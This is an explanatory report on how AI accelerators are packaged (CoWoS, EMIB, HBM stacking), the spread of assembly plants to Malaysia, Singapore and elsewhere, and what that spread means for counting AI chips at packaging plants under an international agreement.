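# The spread of chip assembly and packaging to Southeast Asia and India, and what it means for monitoring AI chip production

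## What assembly, test and packaging plants do

A computer chip passes through two kinds of factory. The first, a wafer fab, builds circuits on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, in thousands of steps over several weeks. The finished wafer carries many copies of the same chip. The second factory cuts up the wafer, mounts each chip in a package that protects it and gives it electrical contacts, and tests the result. This second stage is called assembly, test and packaging, or the back end.

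Chip companies have run assembly, test and packaging plants in Southeast Asia for half a century and are now building more in Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam and India. Most of these plants do ordinary assembly, which means cutting up finished wafers, mounting the chips in standard packages or modules, and testing them. A much smaller group, mostly in Taiwan, does accelerator packaging, which means joining the large processors that run AI systems, known as accelerators, to stacks of very fast memory. The distinction matters politically because several proposals for an international agreement on AI would have inspectors count AI chips at the plants that package them.

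### From wafer to shipment

The South Korean memory maker SK hynix breaks ordinary assembly into eight steps. A wafer arrives already tested, so the plant knows which of its chips work. Grinding wheels first thin the wafer from the back, to about 200 to 250 micrometres for single-chip packages and further for stacked chips. A diamond-edged saw, or a laser if the wafer is too thin for a blade, then cuts along the blank lanes between the chips to separate them into pieces called dies. A machine picks the good dies off the tape that held the wafer together and glues them to a substrate, a thin board with wiring inside. The failed dies stay on the tape as scrap, so a plant always ships fewer packages than the number of dies it receives.

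The plant next connects the die electrically to the substrate, commonly by wire bonding or flip-chip bonding. Wire bonding runs fine metal wires, usually gold, from pads on the die to pads on the substrate, and attaches them with heat, pressure and vibration. In flip-chip bonding, the die sits face down and small solder bumps on its surface join it to the substrate. The die and the substrate expand by different amounts as they warm up, which would crack the bumps, so the plant fills the gap between the die and the substrate with a polymer.

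The plant then moulds an epoxy compound around the die to seal it. A laser engraves the surface with the chip type, the maker and any codes the customer wants, which help trace the cause of any later failure. The plant then attaches solder balls to the underside that will connect the package to a circuit board. Many packages share one strip of substrate until this point, when a blade cuts them apart. The single packages go onto trays for testing.

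A computer processor goes through slightly different steps. Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* (2025) describes how machines place a metal lid over the die to spread heat, with a layer of heat-conducting material in between. The chips then go through burn-in, a period of high voltage and high temperature that makes weak chips fail in the factory rather than in a customer's machine. The remaining chips go through electrical tests and a simulation of ordinary use under different operating systems, and those that pass are loaded onto trucks.

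The unit one would count changes as chips move through the plant. They arrive as wafers, pass through the middle of the plant as loose dies, and leave as finished packages, each with its own markings and test result.

### Who does the work

Some chipmakers package and test their own chips. Intel has assembly and test factories around the world, and Texas Instruments' *Expanding our back-end manufacturing to support customer growth* describes the company's own lines, from the wafer saw to the final test. Other companies, including Nvidia, design chips but own no factories, so they pay others to make, package and test their chips. They can buy wafers from a foundry, which makes chips to its customers' designs and may package them too. TSMC of Taiwan, the largest foundry, does this for AI processors with a process called CoWoS. The wafers can instead go to an outsourced semiconductor assembly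 and test company (OSAT), which packages and tests chips made by other firms. The two largest OSATs are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States.

These companies also pass work among themselves. Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, an analysis from the market research firm IDC, reports that TSMC has too little CoWoS capacity and that part of the work goes to ASE, chiefly wafer testing and the last stage of mounting on a substrate. In June 2026 the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES's *台積電結盟Amkor撼動全球封測版圖？* (2026) reported that TSMC had signed a ten-year contract with Amkor to expand packaging in Arizona. Work also moves the other way. ASE faced pressure in 2024 because some of its clients had begun to do their own testing, according to the research firm TrendForce's *Top 10 OSAT Companies of 2024 Revealed* (2025). A single chip may therefore pass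 through two or three companies between the fab and the customer, and a full account of it would require records from each.

Terry Tsao, who heads the Taiwan office of the industry association SEMI, told the Taiwanese weekly 今周刊, in *矽格、台星科、南茂...台廠封測小巨人出列！*, that designers of the newest chips have to plan the packaging and testing from the start. He used to think of design, fabrication, packaging and test as a relay race. Ordinary assembly still works more or less that way, and the ease of the handover helps explain why companies could move assembly, packaging and test to another continent.

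### Why the work moved to Southeast Asia

In 1972 Intel opened a five-acre assembly plant in Penang, Malaysia, its first production site outside the United States. The usual explanation is wages. According to *How Malaysia Became a Superpower in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, on the blog techovedas, American and Japanese chipmakers were competing hard in the 1970s and moved assembly to countries with cheaper labour, while Malaysia offered a free trade zone and financial incentives to firms that came. A blog is weak evidence for economic history, but the account fits the work involved, since finished wafers are easy to ship and assembly then needed many workers.

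It also needed little money. AMCHAM Malaysia's company profile, *Intel Malaysia*, reports that Intel's plant there started with 100 workers and RM1.6 million. A World Bank case study, *Intel in Malaysia*, gives RM100 million for the same plant, but that is hard to reconcile with Intel's own history. According to Intel, the fire that destroyed the site in May 1975 caused $2.5 million in damage, more than the company had first invested there.

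The fire illustrates how portable assembly was. By then the plant had about 1,000 workers and Intel depended on it. Within an hour, only the cafeteria was standing. The staff turned it into a workshop and took over other manufacturers' factories during evening and night shifts, at the peak running production in about five places at once. Output stayed at an acceptable level until the rebuilt plant opened in early 1976. According to the World Bank, Intel added a test plant at the site in 1978 and began product design there in 1990.

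Other companies followed, and the region is still much stronger in the back end than in making wafers. SEMI (2026) reports that companies expect to start up 64 new fabs in Asia by 2029, only six of them in Southeast Asia. Malaysia remains a major centre for OSATs. Intel, Amkor and the South Korean firm Hana Micron have assembly and test operations in Vietnam.

None of the world's ten largest OSATs is a Southeast Asian company. TrendForce's revenue figures for 2024, grouped by home country, are as follows.

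| Home of the firm | Firms in the top ten | Revenue in 2024 (US$ billion) | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | ASE, Powertech, KYEC, ChipMOS | 22.4 | 54% |
| China | JCET, Tongfu, HT-Tech, WiseRoad | 11.9 | 29% |
| United States | Amkor | 6.3 | 15% |
| South Korea | Hana Micron | 0.9 | 2% |

These figures probably overstate Taiwan's share, because ASE also assembles whole electronic products for other companies. That business brought in 39% of its revenue at the end of 2025, according to TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026). If the proportion was similar in 2024, excluding that business leaves Taiwan with about 44% of the top ten's revenue and China with about 35%. China is also gaining. Based on the 2023 revenues in Evertiq's *Chinese firms gain ground in 2024 top 10 OSAT ranking* (2025), its firms' share rose three points from 26% in 2023 to 2024. The 2025 ranking includes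 five Chinese companies, up from four, according to Li's *China claims five places in 2025 global OSAT top 10*. Zeng estimates that Taiwanese and Chinese companies together hold more than 70% of the whole market, including firms outside the top ten.

These figures have two limitations. First, a firm may have plants outside its home country. Amkor is American and packages chips in Vietnam, and ASE is Taiwanese and plans to enlarge its site in the Philippines. Second, the OSAT market excludes packaging that chipmakers and foundries do for themselves. The table therefore omits TSMC's own packaging of AI processors, so a large share of the OSAT market does not amount to a large share of accelerator packaging.

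### From pledge to output

News reports about a new plant usually give the size of the investment and a date, which don't show how many chips the plant can ship, or whether it can ship any. A plant goes through five stages between the first announcement and steady production, and press releases tend not to distinguish between them.

A new plant begins with a pledge of money. In December 2021 Intel promised a further US$7.1 billion for Malaysia, including a new packaging plant in Penang that it expected to start production in 2024 (SoyaCincau, *Intel continues expansion with RM30B investment in Malaysia, creating 4,000 new jobs*, 2021). When a company makes such a pledge, it may not have built anything yet. A government target is even weaker evidence that a plant will be built, because it doesn't commit any company to build one. Vietnam's plan for ten testing and packaging plants by 2030,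 described in SEMI's February 2026 review of the region, is one such target.

The next stage is a finished building, with the clean rooms, power and water that the work requires. Reporters often cover plant openings, but these can be misleading because companies hold the ceremony whenever it suits them, sometimes before the machines are installed and sometimes after production has begun. For example, the Taiwanese firm Chipbond opened its plant in Penang in February 2026, after an investment of nearly US$200 million. The ceremony showed that the building existed, but not how much the plant was producing.

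The company then installs the tools, which is often the larger expense. ASE's spending plan for 2026 includes about $4 billion for new plants and infrastructure and about $6.5 billion for production equipment, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *封測五雄砸逾4,600億擴產 應對AI熱潮引爆產能需求*. ASE had 13 new buildings and eight conversions under way. Its chief operating officer, Tien Wu, said that demand was no longer in doubt and that the difficulty was how fast the company could build plants, install equipment and bring capacity into use. Each of these tasks can run late on its own.

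A plant cannot ship a customer's product from a fully equipped line until that customer has qualified the line. To do this, the customer tries out its own chip on the line, tests the resulting packages and approves the line for that product. Each customer has to approve the line separately, and approval for a simple package does not cover a difficult one.

The last stage is volume output, when the line ships qualified products in commercial quantities. Even then, production can be below capacity. ASE, for example, used around 80% of its packaging and test capacity at the end of 2025.

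A large company will have plants at several of these stages in the same year. According to TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026), Amkor brought a new type of package into volume production in 2025, "made progress" in Vietnam and broke ground in Arizona. Only the first of these clearly describes volume output. The Arizona plant was still a commitment on which construction had just begun, and "progress" in Vietnam could mean almost any stage.

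### Why anyone would monitor chip production

Governments that agreed to limit the most powerful AI systems, or to tell each other about them, would want some way to check that the others were complying. Software is easy to copy and hide, but the chips that train and run large AI systems are physical objects made in a small number of very expensive factories. A government that knew how many had been made, and where they went, would have a rough upper limit on what the other side could be doing. A monitoring point is a stage of production where inspectors could count or check AI chips under an international agreement. A good monitoring point is one that every AI chip has to pass through, at few enough sites for inspectors to cover them all, and where inspectors can tell an AI chip from any other. Packaging looks promising because the processor and its memory are joined at that stage, and few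 plants can do this so far.

Packaging plants could become a poor place to monitor AI chip production if accelerator packaging spreads fast enough beyond Taiwan and a few allies. The number of new back-end plants in Southeast Asia and India is not enough to tell whether it will. A plant that puts memory chips or car chips into standard packages does not add to the places where someone could assemble an AI accelerator, unless its owner can convert it to that work. How easily an owner could do so depends on what accelerator packaging requires that ordinary assembly does not.

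## How packaging an AI accelerator differs from ordinary assembly

An AI accelerator moves large amounts of data between its processor and its memory, and the speed of this transfer often limits how fast the chip can run. Adding more wires can speed it up. An ordinary memory module exchanges 64 bits at a time with a processor. A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type that accelerators use, exchanges 1,024 (Patel, Xie and Wong 2023, *AI Capacity Constraints*). The wires also have to be short, a few millimetres rather than centimetres, because longer ones use too much power.

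Conventional packaging does not work for modern AI chips because an ordinary package substrate has no room for the many short wires they need, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Accelerator packaging adds a layer of much finer wiring. In most accelerators this layer is an interposer, a thin sheet that lies on top of the substrate and carries the processor and the memory stacks side by side. The work is difficult mostly because interposers are large and fragile and the chips that go on them are expensive.

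### Stacking the memory

HBM goes through its own packaging process before it reaches the accelerator. The memory makers SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produce nearly all of it. They make vertical metal connections, called through-silicon vias, through each memory die, stack the dies on a base die that controls them, and bond the layers with heat and pressure. In 2023 a stack typically had eight memory dies, and products with 12 were on the way. Patel and colleagues considered the stacking, rather than the memory dies themselves, the main challenge in making HBM.

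Taller stacks fail more often because one bad joint ruins the whole stack. Watson, Singh and colleagues (2026), at the chip research institute imec, modelled this in *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs*. If each die has a 99% chance of bonding correctly, as they assumed, 87.8% of stacks with 12 memory dies work, and 84.3% of stacks with 16. The true figures probably differ, since the 99% is an assumption and the model leaves out the extra warping and cracking that thinner dies suffer in tall stacks.

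A plant that stacks HBM therefore has some of the skills that accelerator packaging requires, but it makes only a component. Another line, usually in another company's plant, joins the finished stacks to a processor.

### CoWoS step by step

TSMC's CoWoS is the most widely used process for joining the chips in an AI accelerator. The name stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, the order in which the parts are joined. The first half, chip-on-wafer (CoW), attaches the chips to a wafer of interposers. The second half, wafer-on-substrate (WoS), attaches each interposer, with its chips, to a substrate. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues at TSMC, describes the sequence.

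TSMC makes the interposer first. In the original version of CoWoS, it is a piece of silicon made in much the same way as a chip, with several layers of copper wiring, through-silicon vias and capacitors that steady the power supply. It is difficult to make because it is larger than the area a lithography machine can print at once, which is only about 26 by 33 millimetres. The industry calls this area, roughly 830 square millimetres, one reticle. A large processor die can fill nearly all of it, and the interposer needs room for the memory as well. TSMC therefore prints up to four adjoining areas and stitches their wiring together.

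Errors at the seams can ruin an interposer, and larger interposers are more likely to contain a defect. In the imec model, the share of usable interposers is 64.9% for an accelerator resembling AMD's MI300X and 43.5% for one twice as large. The model probably overstates these losses, because small defects often don't harm wiring this coarse. A bad interposer also costs little if the plant finds it before mounting any chips.

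The next step, CoW, puts the expensive parts at risk. The plant takes processor dies and HBM stacks that have passed their own tests and bonds them to the interposer wafer through tiny solder bumps, 30 to 60 micrometres apart. It then fills the gaps and adds moulding compound, as in ordinary assembly. If a chip is slightly out of place, some of its bumps may not connect.

The plant then grinds the back of the wafer until the ends of the vias appear, adds larger solder bumps there, and cuts the wafer into modules, as WikiChip describes. Each module holds a complete set of processor dies and memory. The silicon underneath them is only about 100 micrometres thick, according to Patel and colleagues, and can crack or peel away from the layers around it.

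WoS is closer to ordinary flip-chip assembly. The plant solders each module to a substrate and fits a metal lid or a stiffening ring. The main difference is again size. Hu and colleagues' test package measured 70 by 76 millimetres. The moulding compound shrinks more than silicon as it cools, by 7 parts per million per degree against 2.6, according to an Amkor research director quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Rise Of Panel-Level Packaging*. Large assemblies therefore tend to bend, and a bent module may not touch the substrate at every bump.

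Finally, the plant tests the finished package. A new design also has to survive much harsher tests than those each unit goes through. Hu and colleagues put their design through 1,500 cycles between −40°C and 125°C, and kept packages at 150°C for 1,500 hours, or about two months.

When a package fails at the end of assembly, the processor dies and memory inside it are lost too. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the four largest American designers of AI chips spent about $52 billion on components in 2025. Packaging (CoWoS) accounted for about 16% of this, memory (HBM) for 60% and processor dies for 13%. A packaging mistake can therefore destroy parts worth several times as much as the packaging.

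The more parts a package has, the more likely a mistake becomes. The MI300X-like accelerator in the imec model has 12 parts attached to the interposer: eight memory stacks and four stacks of processor dies. If each attachment succeeds 99% of the time, 88.6% of the packages work, and the plant throws away about one in nine. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports TSMC's claim that yields on its largest CoWoS packages in volume production consistently exceed 98%. To reach 98% with 12 parts, a plant has to get each attachment right about 99.8% of the time. A new entrant could buy similar machines and still lose a lot of money while learning to reach that rate.

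### Other ways to join the chips

CoWoS comes in several versions. CoWoS-S uses the single silicon interposer described above, and TSMC's *CoWoS* gives the interposer's maximum size as 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres. For larger sizes, the company recommends CoWoS-R or CoWoS-L. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with polymer and copper wiring, which bends more easily but has lines no narrower than 2 micrometres. CoWoS-L, which Nvidia uses for its recent accelerators, embeds small silicon bridges in a sheet of moulding compound where two chips exchange data.

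The bridges have lines as narrow as 0.8 micrometres, so CoWoS-L can provide dense wiring where it is needed without one huge piece of silicon. TSMC can also test each bridge and discard the bad ones. But the process is longer, because the plant has to form copper posts on a carrier wafer, place the bridges among them, mould everything together, polish the surface flat and add wiring on both faces. Hu and colleagues' test interposer contained more than ten bridges. The process is also harder, and Epoch AI gives yields of 95–99% for CoWoS-S and somewhat lower ones for CoWoS-L.

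Intel's EMIB process sets the silicon bridges directly into the substrate, so there is no interposer wafer to make, fill with chips and cut up. TrendForce expects this to cost less than CoWoS if yields are similar. But the substrate is harder to make, because it has to hold the bridges in exactly the right places. A newer version, EMIB-T, runs vertical channels through the bridges to bring power straight up to the chips. Intel (2026) says the latest HBM requires this. EMIB-T is still unproven at scale, according to TrendForce, and Intel is preparing it for high-volume production to supply customers in 2027.

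Foveros, another Intel process, stacks dies vertically. A machine places small dies on a silicon wafer, an oven bonds them, epoxy fills the gaps, and water-cooled blades cut the wafer into packages. These steps closely resemble CoW, but Intel also uses Foveros for laptop processors, so a plant with a Foveros line may never have handled HBM.

The industry is also preparing to replace round interposer wafers with rectangular panels. Rectangular interposers leave unused space at the edge of a round wafer, and the waste grows with the size of the interposer. Teck Lee, a research director at ASE, told Semiconductor Engineering that a 300-millimetre panel has little advantage over a wafer until interposers exceed about 3.5 reticles. An analyst at the market research firm Yole expects TSMC to use panels for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which has an interposer size of 9.5 reticles. Based on geometry alone,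 a wafer could hold five square interposers of that size, and a panel measuring 310 by 310 millimetres could hold nine.

Panels bend more than wafers, and the industry has no standard panel size, so machines built for one company's panels may not fit another's. Panel packaging is already used for much simpler products, such as chips for smart watches and power management. Those products need lines about 10 micrometres wide, while high-performance computing needs 2 micrometres or less. A plant that advertises panel-level packaging may therefore be far from able to package accelerators.

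### From wafers to accelerators

Companies and analysts usually measure accelerator packaging capacity in wafers per month, meaning interposer wafers. Converting that figure into a number of accelerators requires an estimate of how many packages fit on each wafer. Nvidia's B200 is a well-documented example. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a teardown that found two processor dies, each close to the reticle size limit, and eight HBM stacks from SK hynix, joined with CoWoS-L.

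Notebookcheck puts the interposer at 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres. This is plausible, since two dies of about 800 square millimetres and eight stacks measuring 11 by 11 millimetres cover about 2,570. If each interposer is a 52-millimetre square and the outer 3 millimetres of the wafer are unusable, only 16 fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. The wafer's total area of about 70,700 square millimetres would be enough for 26, but some of it is wasted because the interposers are rectangular and the saw has to cut in straight lines.

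The same calculation gives fewer packages for larger interposers. The table assumes square interposers and leaves out packages that fail.

| Accelerator or process | Interposer size | Packages per wafer | Packages from 1,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 3.3 reticles | 16 | 16,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin, the next generation | 4 reticles | 12 | 12,000 |
| Large CoWoS packages now in volume production | 5.5 reticles | 9 | 9,000 |

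These are estimates, and the true number for the B200 could be a few higher or lower. TSMC says its first CoWoS-L product measured 3.5 reticles, which also gives 16 interposers per wafer. An interposer's shape affects this number more than its area does. Hu and colleagues' test interposer, at 43 by 58 millimetres, was only about 8% smaller than the B200's, but 20 would fit on a wafer.

Packaging 1,000 wafers of B200s would use 32,000 processor dies and 128,000 HBM stacks to make 16,000 packages, each with two dies and eight stacks. At a yield of 95%, a plant would ship about 15,200 accelerators. A less experienced plant that attached each of the ten components correctly 99% of the time would lose about 1,500 packages, even if nothing else went wrong. Each package contains 192 gigabytes of memory, which Epoch AI prices at about $15 per gigabyte, so the lost memory alone would be worth more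 than $4 million.

The table also shows why a forecast of packaging capacity can mislead. If a company doubled its wafers per month while moving from B200-sized packages to 5.5-reticle ones, it would make only about 12% more packages. Each would be more powerful, but an inspector counting packages would see little growth.

### Which plants could package accelerators

A useful test of whether a plant could package AI accelerators is whether it can attach large processor dies and HBM stacks to an interposer, or to a substrate with embedded bridges, with few enough failures that a customer will trust it with the parts. The term "advanced packaging" is less useful because it covers everything from phone modules to CoWoS. Some plants clearly fail the test, but others are closer to passing than their products suggest.

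A plant that makes memory modules solders finished memory packages onto a small circuit board, using connections far coarser than those inside an accelerator. To package accelerators, its owner would have to install an almost entirely new line. The same is true of a plant that puts single memory dies into standard packages. Neither kind of plant does the precise stacking with through-silicon vias that HBM requires, though both are easy to confuse with HBM plants because they handle memory.

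Phone components vary more. A system-in-package module combines several chips with small parts such as capacitors and filters, usually on an ordinary substrate. A plant that makes these modules can place many small parts quickly, but the modules don't need an interposer or wiring as fine as an accelerator's. To package accelerators, the plant would need new equipment for most of the chip-on-wafer (CoW) steps.

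Some phone processors, however, come in fan-out packages, in which the plant builds fine copper wiring around and beneath the die. Patel and colleagues found that CoWoS production could use a fan-out line's equipment for depositing and plating metal, grinding wafers, placing chips, moulding and forming wiring layers. The line's owner would still need to learn to bond HBM and to handle much larger assemblies.

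A server processor made of several smaller dies, known as chiplets, could come from either kind of plant. If the chiplets sit on an ordinary substrate and the memory is elsewhere in the server, the plant has experience with large packages and costly dies, which would help with WoS, but it would still lack CoW. If the plant joins the chiplets with EMIB bridges, as Intel does in some data-centre products, it already does much of what an accelerator requires. To package accelerators with the latest HBM, it would also need substrates with EMIB-T bridges, a supply of HBM and practice in attaching it. An inspector who knew only that a plant packaged server processors could not tell how close it was to packaging accelerators.

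A plant that does only WoS is the hardest case. It handles accelerators every day, but the processor and memory arrive already joined, so the plant can finish an accelerator but could not make one from separate dies and HBM stacks. ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor have long done this work under licence from TSMC, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026). TSMC kept most of the CoW work, which is more profitable and technically harder.

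Such a plant has less to add than the others. TrendForce reports that OSATs preparing for CoW are mainly looking for machines to cut wafers and interposers and machines to bond chips to them. They also need a source of interposers and a process to follow. SPIL has a licence for CoWoS-S and the equipment to package accelerators like Nvidia's older H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. ASE also has its own process, which connects chips through up to 12 layers of fine copper wiring. The company claims about 50 times the connection density of ordinary flip-chip packaging, and more than 200 times with silicon bridges.

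Accelerator packaging is therefore most likely to spread to plants that already do WoS, advanced fan-out or EMIB. To convert, an ordinary assembly plant would have to build most of a new production line inside its existing building.

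## Malaysia and Singapore

Two projects in Malaysia and Singapore go well beyond ordinary assembly. Intel is starting up a plant in Penang, in north-west Malaysia, for its EMIB and Foveros packaging processes, and Micron has been building a plant in Singapore to stack HBM. These are exceptions in the region. Malaysia has about 13% of the world market for chip packaging, assembly and testing, according to SpaceDaily, but most of its plants handle chips for phones, cars and computers.

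### Intel's plant in Penang

Intel calls the project Pelican and the plant PG18. Intel broke ground at the end of 2021, when it pledged about $7 billion for Malaysia, and expected production to begin in 2024. In August 2023 the company said it would quadruple its Foveros capacity by 2025, and that Penang would eventually be its largest site for stacking chips. Intel then ran into financial trouble, losing $16.6 billion in the third quarter of 2024, and by early 2025 it had put the project on indefinite hold and moved the last batch of engineers from Penang to New Mexico, according to CRN Asia's *Intel's Malaysian packaging complex set for first-phase operations this year* (2026).

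Intel revived the project under Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March 2025. He met Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, that December. Gao and Chen reported in *Intel CEO meets Malaysia PM as Intel puts in additional US$208M investment* that Anwar announced a further RM860 million (about $208 million) for Intel's packaging and testing in Malaysia. Intel and Malaysian officials described the new plant as 99% complete.

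CRN Asia still reported the building as 99% complete in March 2026, and Intel described it as almost finished in December 2026. The figure could stay the same for a year because it measured construction progress, not readiness to ship chips.

The sums quoted for the project are also easy to misread. SpaceDaily gives the price of the packaging plant as $7 billion, while Malaysian officials put it at RM12 billion. InvestPenang's *Intel CEO’s Meeting with Penang Chief Minister* explains most of the difference, describing the RM12 billion as capital spent on infrastructure. At the late-2025 exchange rate, that is $2.9 billion, which matches Evertiq's (2025) figure for the plant. The $7 billion was Intel's pledge for its whole Malaysian expansion, which also includes its site at Kulim, near Penang.

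Most of the spending on machines is still to come. Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion on equipment and automation for PG18 in 2027 and 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *英特爾檳城先進封裝廠啟動 兩年擬投27億美元裝機*. Infrastructure brings the total to about $5.6 billion. This would fit within the 2021 pledge and leave about $1.4 billion for other work in Malaysia, but it is unclear whether Intel counts the new equipment towards the pledge.

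### What the plant does, and for whom

Seok-Hee Lee, a former chief executive of SK hynix who has led Intel's packaging business since June 2026, briefed reporters on the plant on 4 December. In 聯合新聞網's coverage of the briefing, the article on the equipment budget reported that first-phase operation had begun, but *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位* put the start at the end of the year. Both gave January 2027 for the opening ceremony, and neither described volume output. On either account, the plant was starting up in December 2026, about two years late, with most of its equipment budget unspent.

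The first phase covers assembly and testing, according to the plan Intel gave Anwar in March. TrendForce's *Intel Ramps Up Advanced Packaging* (2026) reported that the site will also sort and prepare dies and run both EMIB and Foveros lines. PG18 has two production floors with 710,000 square feet (about 66,000 square metres) of clean room. The version of Foveros planned there, Foveros Direct, bonds copper to copper without solder bumps, which allows denser connections between stacked dies.

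An accelerator packaged at PG18 would need parts made elsewhere. Intel makes the silicon bridges in New Mexico, a substrate company builds them into a substrate, and a memory maker supplies the HBM. The substrates may be the hardest part to get. The Taiwanese company Unimicron is working with two Japanese suppliers towards volume production of EMIB-T in 2027, with an initial yield target of only about 50%, according to 电子产品世界's *英特尔 EMIB‑T 技术推进势头强劲，台积电 CoWoS 产能紧张催生订单外溢* (2026). Intel's finance chief, Dave Zinsner, said in autumn 2026 that substrates were already limiting the company's output. Intel expects about 40% more substrate capacity in the second half of 2027, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs* reported. Until then, a lack of substrates could prevent Intel from using its empty floor space in Penang to package accelerators.

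Intel also needs the lines for its own products. It cannot make enough server processors to meet demand, and its current Xeon processors use EMIB to join their computing dies. A newer Xeon adds Foveros Direct. Neither Xeon needs HBM inside the package. PG18 could therefore be busy for years with EMIB and Foveros work while producing few or no AI accelerators.

Outside customers are a better sign of accelerator work. Intel has named Amazon's cloud business AWS, Cisco and Microsoft as EMIB customers, but has not linked any of them to Penang. Microsoft's agreement does not specify the chips, volume or schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*. Intel has also begun the first production of an EMIB-T package measuring nine reticles, for a customer it has not named. Market speculation is that the package is for Google's ninth-generation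 TPU, an AI accelerator that the Taiwanese firm MediaTek is reportedly designing with Google, according to 聯合新聞網's *英特爾先進封裝設計定案 傳聯發科操刀的Google第九代TPU率先採用*.

Intel says HBM from three memory makers has passed qualification for the nine-reticle package, and it expects volumes to rise quickly in 2027. This is strong evidence that Intel can package a large accelerator, but weaker evidence about Penang, because Intel did not give the location of the first production and customers approve each line separately.

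### The puzzle of the memory shipments

Some analysts think, based on trade data, that Intel was already attaching HBM in Malaysia before PG18 started. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* connected a rise in memory exports from South Korea to Malaysia with reports that Intel was expanding EMIB production there. By August, 电子产品世界 reported that about $1.3 billion of HBM had gone to Malaysia, compared with less than $3 billion to Taiwan. The analysts reasoned that only Intel could put that much HBM into chips in Malaysia.

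At the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI uses, $1.3 billion would buy about 87 million gigabytes of memory, enough for some 450,000 accelerators with as much memory as Nvidia's B200. A higher price would reduce the number, but it would still be very large for a plant that had not formally opened. Intel might have done the work in its older Malaysian plants, or much of the memory might have been in Malaysia for another reason, such as testing, storage or onward shipment.

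Some of the growth in South Korea's memory exports to Malaysia probably comes from ordinary chips that used to go through Hong Kong. Malaysia had the fastest growth of any destination for South Korean chip exports in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Malaysia Ranks First in Korean Semiconductor Export Growth*, while exports to Hong Kong fell by more than 14%. The newspaper links the change to American sanctions on China, which have pushed back-end work towards Southeast Asia.

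In August 2026, TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) relayed a report by Taiwan's Economic Daily News that TSMC's overflow orders were going to Intel's Malaysian operations. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources. The claim is plausible because TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, had said in July that the company was focusing on the front half of advanced packaging and would welcome other suppliers for the back half.

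But the two claims support each other less than they seem to. If Intel were doing WoS for TSMC, the memory makers would send the HBM to Taiwan, and the modules would arrive in Malaysia with it already attached. Separate shipments of HBM to Malaysia fit EMIB better, because in EMIB the plant attaches the memory itself. Intel probably did some HBM work in Malaysia in 2026, perhaps to prepare lines for customers, but the evidence does not show that Malaysia was already packaging hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

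### Micron's HBM plant in Singapore

Micron broke ground on an HBM packaging plant in Singapore in January 2025, next to its existing factories. It expected to invest about $7 billion in HBM packaging there by the end of the decade. It planned to start operations in 2026 and expected the plant to add meaningfully to its packaging capacity from 2027. A year later, when Micron broke ground on a separate flash memory factory in Singapore, it said the HBM plant was on schedule to contribute to supply in 2027. On that timetable, the plant was starting up in late 2026 and was not yet producing in volume.

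Micron has about 21% of the HBM market, compared with 57% for SK hynix and 22% for Samsung, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in EDB Singapore's *Prices surge amid supply shortages*. Micron has so far done most of its HBM stacking in Taiwan. If it eventually moved half of that stacking to Singapore and kept the same market share, about a tenth of the world's HBM would come from Singapore.

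The Singapore plant will make only the memory stacks, which another company will attach to a processor. Until now, Micron would nearly always have had to send them to Taiwan for that step. It could now send them to Penang, a few hundred kilometres away. Intel has not named the three suppliers whose HBM it has qualified for EMIB-T, but there are only three large HBM suppliers, so Micron is almost certainly among them. An accelerator's memory could then be stacked in Singapore and its parts joined in Malaysia, and the processor die might be the only part from Taiwan.

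### ASE, Chipbond and the Malaysian companies

Most of Malaysia's other new plants make things far removed from accelerators, though trade reports often describe them as advanced packaging too. Shu (2026), in *Southeast Asia shifts from test-and-pack to multi-center advanced packaging hub*, attributes the shift to the rush for AI chip capacity, demand for local production, and customers who want supply chains less dependent on China or the United States. These are good reasons to build in Malaysia, but they don't show what the plants make.

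ASE is the most important case, because it already does WoS for accelerators in Taiwan and has been preparing for CoW. It has packaged chips in Penang since the 1990s and opened its fifth plant there in February 2025, as part of an expansion from about 1 million to 3.4 million square feet. When ASE planned the expansion in 2022, it emphasised image sensors and power chips connected by copper clips instead of wires, neither of which involves an interposer or HBM.

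Still, ASE could bring accelerator packaging to Penang sooner than a company starting from scratch. 电子产品世界 reported that ASE's chief operating officer, Tien Wu, said the company could buy substrates and do assembly and final testing for customers who choose EMIB-T. He did not name a site. Penang would be a natural candidate because ASE has new space there and Intel is nearby, but ASE would need to install the equipment and get each customer's approval.

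Chipbond's new Penang plant does work much less related to accelerators. It adds solder bumps to wafers, tests chips and makes wafer-level packages. These packages are formed before the wafer is cut into chips, so each is about the size of its chip. Evertiq's *Chipbond opens advanced semiconductor facility in Penang* (2026) gives the planned capacity as 10,000 wafers and 100 million of these packages per month. If both figures describe the same production, each wafer yields about 10,000 packages, compared with about 16 for a wafer of B200 interposers. Chipbond expected customers to qualify the plant in the first quarter of 2026, so it may well reach full output before PG18 does, but this would not add any capacity for accelerators.

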